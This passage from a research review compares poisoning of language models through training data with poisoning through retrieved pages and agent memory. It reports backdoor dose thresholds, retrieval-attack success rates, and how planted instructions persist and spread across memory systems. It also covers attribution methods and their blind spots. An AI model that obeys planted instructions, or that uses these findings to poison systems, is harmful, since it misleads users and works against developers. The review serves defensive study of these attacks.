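Suppose instead that passage 3 is a copy of passage 1. Removing either copy leaves the other, so the probability might fall only from 0.90 to 0.89. Each copy would score about 0.01, although removing both would lower the probability to about 0.30. Removing one passage at a time can therefore make an answer seem not to depend much on any passage, when it depends heavily on a claim that several passages repeat. Leave-one-out tests on training data have the same problem.

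ContextCite reduces this problem by removing random combinations. It keeps or drops each passage with equal probability, records the probability *P* of the original answer, and repeats this for several combinations. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*₅*v*₅

Each *v* is 1 if its passage was present and 0 if absent, *b* is a constant, and the *w*'s are the passages' scores. The fitting method sets a score to zero unless the passage clearly helps predict the results. Some combinations leave out both copies of passage 1, so the formula would give each copy roughly half the credit.

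Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that in ordinary news summarisation and question answering, each statement by Llama-3-8B usually depended on few sentences, even when the context was long. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the answer's probability by at least a factor of two. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, two of 98 sentences seemed to be mainly responsible for the answer, and testing 32 random combinations of sentences was enough to show this. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which builds on this work, also needs few combinations because few sentences tend to matter. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls it takes to estimate the leave-one-out scores of all passages at once.

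The team also used ContextCite to detect poisoned passages, and it identified them consistently. An operator could do the same, but an outside auditor of a commercial assistant usually can't edit its context or see its probabilities. With search agents, removing a page might also change what the agent searches for next, and deleting the page only from the final context would miss that effect.

### How concentrated influence is in ordinary training data

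For several outputs, Grosse and colleagues scanned more than five million training sequences and found that the sequences' influence was very uneven. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. The highest scores in the 52-billion-parameter model roughly followed a power law, in which doubling a threshold always divides the number of scores above it by the same factor. Very high scores are rare under a power law, but much more common than under a bell curve.

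This is less concentrated than it sounds, because 1% of five million sequences is still 50,000. For the eight outputs Grosse and colleagues plotted, no sequence scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the sequence would make the whole answer about 2.7 times as probable. The team concluded that these outputs came from many sequences combined.

Ruis and colleagues compared 40 factual questions with 40 mathematical ones for each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored five million documents, containing 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on the models' answers. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, single documents usually had more influence on factual answers than on mathematical ones. For 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, at least one of the 500 highest-scoring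 documents (the top 0.01%) stated the answer. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The documents that influenced mathematical answers often demonstrated a method, such as how to calculate a slope, and tended to have similar influence on every question that needed the same method.

A planted false fact might therefore need fewer documents than a planted error in reasoning, but the reasoning error could affect more questions. This is only a guess, since the data was not poisoned. The comparison also depends on the measure. In the larger model, the top documents held a slightly larger share of the influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones, though Ruis and colleagues say this could be noise. Their sample may also have missed some of the most influential documents.

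Later studies have tested dependence by retraining models. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) went back to saved copies of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model. They chose facts that the models had learned during a short stretch of pretraining, then repeated that stretch with some documents replaced. Replacing every document that mentioned both parts of a chosen fact (0.5% to 4.7% of documents) lowered accuracy on those facts, but it was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would achieve. Only replacing every document that mentioned either part (17.3% to 43.7% of documents) stopped the models from learning the facts.

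Some of the remaining knowledge may have come from documents the model read before the repeated stretch. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this by training from scratch, and still found broad support for many facts. Their Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts they tested. A model trained without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, and without many that mentioned only one, failed on just 261 of these. Removing the obvious sources of a fact therefore often doesn't stop a model from learning it, although some relevant sentences probably got past the filter because names can take many forms.

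Other work measures influence on the model as a whole. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) scores training examples by how far each one moved the model's weights toward their final values. It covers Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the researchers sorted sampled examples into five equal groups by how hard the text was to predict. Each group supplied about 15% to 25% of the total influence throughout training, so no level of difficulty dominated. But group averages could hide a few extreme examples. The most influential subjects shifted during training from literature toward science and technology.

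Looking only at the highest-scoring document can be misleading. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) compares the influence of text about a question's subject with the influence of text about expressing confidence. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, comparing the ten highest-scoring examples of each kind led to a different conclusion from comparing only the top one.

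### From existing text to planted text

One output can depend heavily on a few texts even when no text has much influence on the model's behaviour in general. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and a different document supplies half of the influence on each answer. Each document then supplies only 0.005% of the influence on all the answers together. Someone who wants to change many answers needs either many documents or one that affects many questions. In retrieval, a page that many searches return can have that wider effect.

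A document's high influence score can also result from which documents it is compared with. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, added material about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on companies and politicians. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on 118 of these edits and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. (Gnauck belongs to the volunteer group.) In all five runs, the ten most influential documents for questions about animal welfare were the group's edits. But the edits made up half of the training documents and probably nearly all of the text on animal welfare, so almost any text on the subject might have ranked highest.

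Brazilek and colleagues claim that a small editing campaign shapes how language models handle animal welfare. Their evidence is that fine-tuning a model on the edits made it better at predicting text about animal welfare, with perplexity falling from 11.9 to 8.4. According to the abstract, the test text was kept out of training, but the methods section seems to describe testing on the same passages used for training. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure what a chatbot says. They also did not test the edits in a full pretraining corpus, where the edits would compete with everything else on the subject.

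Even an accurate influence score for an existing document doesn't show what a new one would do. An influence function predicts the effect of a small change to the finished model, whereas newly planted text would enter a different training run, perhaps at another stage and among different documents. Grosse and colleagues found that a sequence had significant influence only when phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer, so a new document with the same information in the opposite order might have almost no effect. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly notes that, when developers choose training data, the examples that influenced a model most in the past need not be the best ones to show it next.

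Low scores don't prove safety either. In the pretraining experiments where 250 poisoned documents installed a backdoor and 100 did not, removing one of the 250 would probably have changed very little. A leave-one-out test could therefore have scored every poisoned document near zero, even though the backdoor depended entirely on them.

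## The two routes compared: amount, reach, duration and removal

Researchers have measured training-time and inference-time poisoning with different models, planted text and definitions of success. The table lists the main results, with pretraining data in the first three rows and retrieved text in the last two.

| Study | Planted amount | Share of total | Effect | Conditions | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
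| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents (420,000 tokens) | 0.00016% of training tokens | Perplexity over 200 points higher | Trigger present, no post-training | 13B parameters |
| Hu and colleagues | About 500,000 documents | 0.1% of training tokens | Harmful command in 50.9% of tries | Trigger present, after clean post-training | 4B parameters |
| Graf and colleagues | About 10,000 short passages (520,000 tokens) | 0.001% of training tokens | Preference score up 11.2 points before fine-tuning, 2.3 after | No trigger | 1.3B parameters |
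| Zou and colleagues | 5 texts per question | 0.0002% of the database, about 96% of the passages read | Planted answer to 97% of questions | Texts already in the database | PaLM 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 13 words on one page | 0.1% of the words that searches returned | Fictional item in 30.7% of reports, 50.6% after exposure | Simulated insertion | GPT-4o-mini in Co-STORM |

The 250 documents were a tiny share of the corpus, as the retrieved texts were of the database or the web. The documents changed the model's output only after one phrase. The retrieved texts were a noticeable part of the model's input, and the 13 words made up about a third of the search snippet that contained them.

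### Why effect divided by share is a poor measure

The studies cannot be ranked by dividing each effect by the share of poisoned content, because perplexity points, preference points and percentages of answers have no common scale. The ratio is also misleading within a single study.

In Graf's 1.3B model before fine-tuning, a 0.001% share of the corpus raised the preference score by 11.2 points, and a 0.1% share raised it by 19.0. That is 11,200 points per percent of the corpus for the smaller share and 190 for the larger. The smaller share looks 59 times as powerful per percent, although its total effect was smaller, because the effect levels off as the share grows.

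Adding unrelated text to the total also inflates the ratio. Zou's attack succeeded 97% of the time in a database of 2.7 million passages and 95% of the time in one of 21 million. It was slightly less effective in the larger database, but its effect relative to the poisoned share of the passages was almost eight times as large.

A fairer measure is the number of texts needed to produce a chosen effect under stated conditions. This number still leaves out planted texts that never reach the corpus or the context. If a fraction *s* of them does, someone who needs *n* texts there has to plant about *n*/*s*. Graf and colleagues estimated this fraction for web comments, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure it for live search.

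### How the effect changes with amount and size

In Souly's experiments, the backdoor had a rough threshold: 100 documents failed to produce it, 250 worked, and 500 were not clearly better. In Graf's experiments, the preference grew more gradually with dose, though in the 1.3B model before fine-tuning it had almost levelled off by 0.01%.

Graf and colleagues describe their doses as shares of the training corpus, but the number of planted tokens fits the results before fine-tuning at least as well. Each corpus was proportional to the model's size, so a small model with a large share of planted text could receive about as many planted tokens as a large model with a small share. The table pairs such cases.

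| Smaller model | Rise in points | Larger model | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M, 260,000 tokens (0.01%) | 9.5 | 709M, 284,000 tokens (0.001%) | 11.1 |
| 150M, 600,000 tokens (0.01%) | 16.0 | 1.3B, 520,000 tokens (0.001%) | 11.2 |
| 65M, 2.6 million tokens (0.1%) | 18.6 | 709M, 2.8 million tokens (0.01%) | 17.6 |
| 150M, 6 million tokens (0.1%) | 20.1 | 1.3B, 5.2 million tokens (0.01%) | 18.7 |

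In three of the four pairs, a tenfold difference in share had little effect on the result. This is surprising because a preference with no trigger should have to compete with everything else in the corpus. The study does not discuss the pattern. One possible reason is that the test passages had the same form as the planted ones, and ordinary web text seldom compares the two companies in that way. Larger models may also learn more from each passage, which would offset the extra clean text.

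The pattern disappears after fine-tuning. In the first pair, the 65M model kept 5.5 of its 9.5 points and the 709M model kept 1.5 of its 11.1. Larger models thus lost more of Graf's preference in post-training but retained Hu's backdoor better. Hu and colleagues hypothesise that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, but that doesn't explain why a preference would behave differently.

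At inference time, lengthening a planted text soon stops making it more effective, and altering more pages mainly raises the chance of exposure. When Zhang and colleagues altered results from a whole forum community instead of one page, OmniThink's exposure rate rose from 57.4% to 86.4%. But its mention rate when exposed fell from 37.8% to 23.1%, so its overall mention rate hardly changed.

*POISONCRAFT* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in closed databases. Retrieving more passages makes a planted one more likely to be included but harder for the model to focus on.

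### How many users and questions each route reaches

Every user of a poisoned model gets the same weights, but a backdoor affects only those whose context contains the trigger. Hu and colleagues tested two triggers. One was a string that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would also have to place it where the agent will read it. That attack needs both routes, because training data installs the behaviour and text planted at inference time activates it. The other trigger could occur in a user's own request, so it needed no further planting.

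Poisoned training data can also affect a model's answers on subjects the data doesn't cover. Chaudhari and colleagues trained models on poisoned reasoning examples and changed the models' answers on tasks absent from the data, with success rates above 70%. The same examples raised the models' scores on standard benchmarks, which would give developers a reason to train on them.

A retrieved page affects only the answers to questions for which a system retrieves it, but it can affect several companies' models at once. Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 recurring user-generated pages, so altering one of them could have changed reports from both. But the two agents used the same search service, and products with different search systems would probably share fewer pages.

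### Delay and duration

Planted training text has no effect until a developer has collected it, trained a model on it and released that model, which usually takes months. A web page can affect an answer as soon as a search engine has indexed it. When Liu and colleagues tested deployed products, one AI search platform cited a paid-for post within an hour.

A poisoned model can stay poisoned for as long as people use it. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training, but many finished models never get that much more training. If the developer has published the weights, other people can keep running the old version after a corrected one comes out.

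A planted page can lose its influence within minutes if a moderator deletes it, or more gradually if it drops in the search rankings. It can also stay influential through several generations of models. Zhang and colleagues note that Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Their experiments captured a single point in time, so they don't show how long the same pages keep being retrieved.

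### Tracing a claim to its source

Someone who reads a search agent's report can often trace a planted claim to the page it came from. Among reports with exposure, Co-STORM cited the altered page every time, STORM 72.5% of the time and OmniThink 60.0%. A citation gives the reader a page to check, although it does not show that a stranger added the relevant sentence. Operators of closed databases have other options. For example, *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) is about finding the texts responsible for a poisoned answer.

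A claim learned in training usually comes with no lead to its source. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, an ordinary Qwen3-8B model that accepted a false fact in its prompt almost always cited the prompt as the source. Models trained on documents about a false fact tended to present it as their own knowledge and could make up supporting details. The developer may not be able to trace the claim either, because attribution methods often fail to find the documents behind a fact.

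### Removing planted text

Deleting a page or blocking it from an assistant's searches stops it from affecting later answers, without any change to the model, once search engines have dropped their copies. Other sites may still carry the same claim.

Deleting a page does not change a model already trained on it. It may not protect later models either, because web archives keep dated snapshots that developers can still train on. Graf and colleagues warn that repairing a model pretrained on poisoned data may require retraining it from scratch.

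Further training takes less computation but is unreliable. It nearly eliminated one of Souly's backdoors but only partly corrected Tian and Rizoiu's false facts. In both cases the researchers knew what to correct, whereas a developer who doesn't know what someone has planted has to rely on ordinary post-training.

Developers have one advantage over people who poison training data. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker must choose the planted text first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Operators of live search systems have much less time for such checks, because a page can change between one question and the next.

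### The same information in context and in training

All these comparisons involve different planted texts. A few experiments have given models the same information by both routes, but to study learning in general rather than poisoning.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or placed the documents in its context. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the context, because much of the content was repeated. The facts concerned fictional people or used nonsense words, so the model couldn't have learned them in pretraining.

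One test asked a model to name fictional celebrities from their descriptions. The training text always gave these celebrities' names before their descriptions, but it presented other celebrities in both orders. The model was almost always right when the text was in its context, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it tended to give names that had come after descriptions in training.

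This is partly because training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A but doesn't directly raise the probability of A after B. When the sentence is in the context, the model can use it together with the question to work out the answer in either direction.

The advantage of context was smaller in other tests. One set of 2,200 short articles described a made-up system of 110 categories, where each category inherited properties from broader ones. Context helped most when a question reversed a stated fact or combined two facts. It helped very little when the articles gave only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest. Fine-tuned models also did better than chance on reversed facts in this set, perhaps because related facts in other articles supported the answer.

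Fine-tuning can generalise more widely than this. When Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out inferences from the documents and added them to the training data, fine-tuning often did better than putting the documents in context. How widely a model applies a fact therefore depends on both the route and what the training text spells out.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also qualifies the result. It compares fine-tuning and in-context learning on artificial languages defined by grammar rules. Fine-tuning worked better on new examples from the same language, and the two methods did equally well on examples from outside it. In-context learning was more sensitive to which tokens the language used, even when the rules were the same.

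Training seems to have the advantage when someone challenges the claim. *Believe It or Not* reports that stating a false fact in the prompt does not make a model believe it deeply. The study counts a belief as deep if the model applies the fact in related contexts and defends it under questioning. Training on synthetic documents often produced such belief, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world. Lampinen's results are compatible with this because they came from facts that didn't conflict with the model's earlier training. The similar comparison with Qwen3-8B used very unequal amounts of content, with one model reading a sentence in its prompt and another training on 10,000 documents.

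That comparison also shows that training affects how much a model relies on its context. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, and stated each document's fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that part of the prompt. The share of answers that relied on the new fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%.

### What a matched poisoning experiment would need

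Searches turned up no study that poisons one model by both routes with matched content. In a simple version, researchers would train two copies of a model, one on clean data and one on the same data plus planted passages, then test each copy with and without those passages in its context.

Write P₀₀ for the rate of the target behaviour with neither kind of poisoning, P₁₀ with poisoned training only, P₀₁ with a poisoned context only, and P₁₁ with both. Then:

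training effect = P₁₀ − P₀₀

context effect = P₀₁ − P₀₀

interaction = P₁₁ − P₁₀ − P₀₁ + P₀₀

Suppose the four rates were 5%, 15%, 45% and 70%. Training alone would add 10 percentage points, context alone would add 40, and their interaction would add another 15. A positive interaction would suggest that a model that has already learned a claim is more easily steered by a page that repeats it.

Researchers comparing the two routes would have to use the same claims, wording, questions and scoring for both. They could not make planted text the same share of the corpus and the context, because a corpus is vastly larger. Instead, they would need to vary the number of planted passages and compare how the effect changes with that number in each route. The corpus and the context would also need comparable amounts of accurate text about each claim. Otherwise, the experiment would partly measure the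 effect of that difference.

The model should go through realistic post-training before the tests. To measure duration, the researchers could test it again after further training on clean data and after removing the planted passages from its context. To account for exposure, they would have to put the passages through real filters and a real search instead of inserting them directly.

Such a study could be done with a manageable amount of compute. Graf's 1.3B model took about nine hours to pretrain on four multi-chip servers. But models that small use retrieved text poorly, so the results might not carry over to current assistants.

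### Memory as a case between the two

If an assistant saves planted text to its memory, the text can affect outputs immediately, as a retrieved page does, and continue to affect them after the original page is gone, as training data does. It usually reaches only one user, or the people who share that memory.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked planted instructions through five open-source memory systems. An agent running GPT-5.6 Luna worked through a series of tasks, such as banking or travel planning. It started each task with a fresh context plus whatever its memory system retrieved. The planted text appeared once, in a tool's output during the first task. The table shows the results for 93 series of three to 35 tasks.

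| Memory system | Stored the planted content (share of runs) | Retrieved it (share of later tasks) | Agent acted on it (share of later tasks) | Agent acted on it at least once (share of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

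During the first task, the agent acted on the instruction just after reading it in 21% to 25% of runs. With A-MEM and Memora, the rate in later tasks was almost as high. As with web pages, much of the difference between systems came from how often they retrieved the planted content. The agent acted on the content about 23% of the time when A-MEM or Graphiti retrieved it, but Graphiti retrieved it far less often. When the researchers refined the texts for each memory system, the agent acted on the instruction in 9% to 46% of later tasks.

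A planted note has less effect when the memory also holds other notes. In a test that mixed all four kinds of work, Yang and colleagues first filled each memory with about 48 ordinary conversations. Four of the five systems still stored the planted text over 95% of the time, but the agent acted on it in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. Because each run contained many tasks, the agent with Memora acted on the planted text at least once in 45.2% of runs.

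A planted note can also spread within an agent's memory, because when the agent acts on the note, the system may record what happened and copy the instruction into that record. In the tests in the table, 18% to 40% of the retrievals of planted content included such later copies, so deleting the original note would not always remove the instruction.

Some earlier studies reported much higher success rates for memory poisoning. MINJA, a 2025 attack that plants false records by asking an agent ordinary questions, got them into memory over 95% of the time and changed the agent's behaviour over 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that these figures come largely from idealised settings.

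Security companies have warned about memory poisoning in commercial products too. Yang and colleagues cite an October 2025 disclosure by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 and a February 2026 post in which Microsoft researchers described the manipulation of AI memory for profit. According to an August 2026 TechRadar article, *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, researchers have demonstrated such attacks against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The article doesn't give success rates.

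*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against planted instructions only partly cover memory poisoning. TechRadar describes a proposal by the security company Forcepoint to store each memory with its source, a risk score and a record of whether the user confirmed it. The system would ask the user before saving a memory that contradicted an earlier one.

Users of some assistants can already read the assistant's stored memories and delete any that look wrong, which nobody can do with a claim in a model's weights. Labels showing where each memory came from would make suspicious ones easier to spot, but only if the system keeps the labels when it rewrites or copies a memory.
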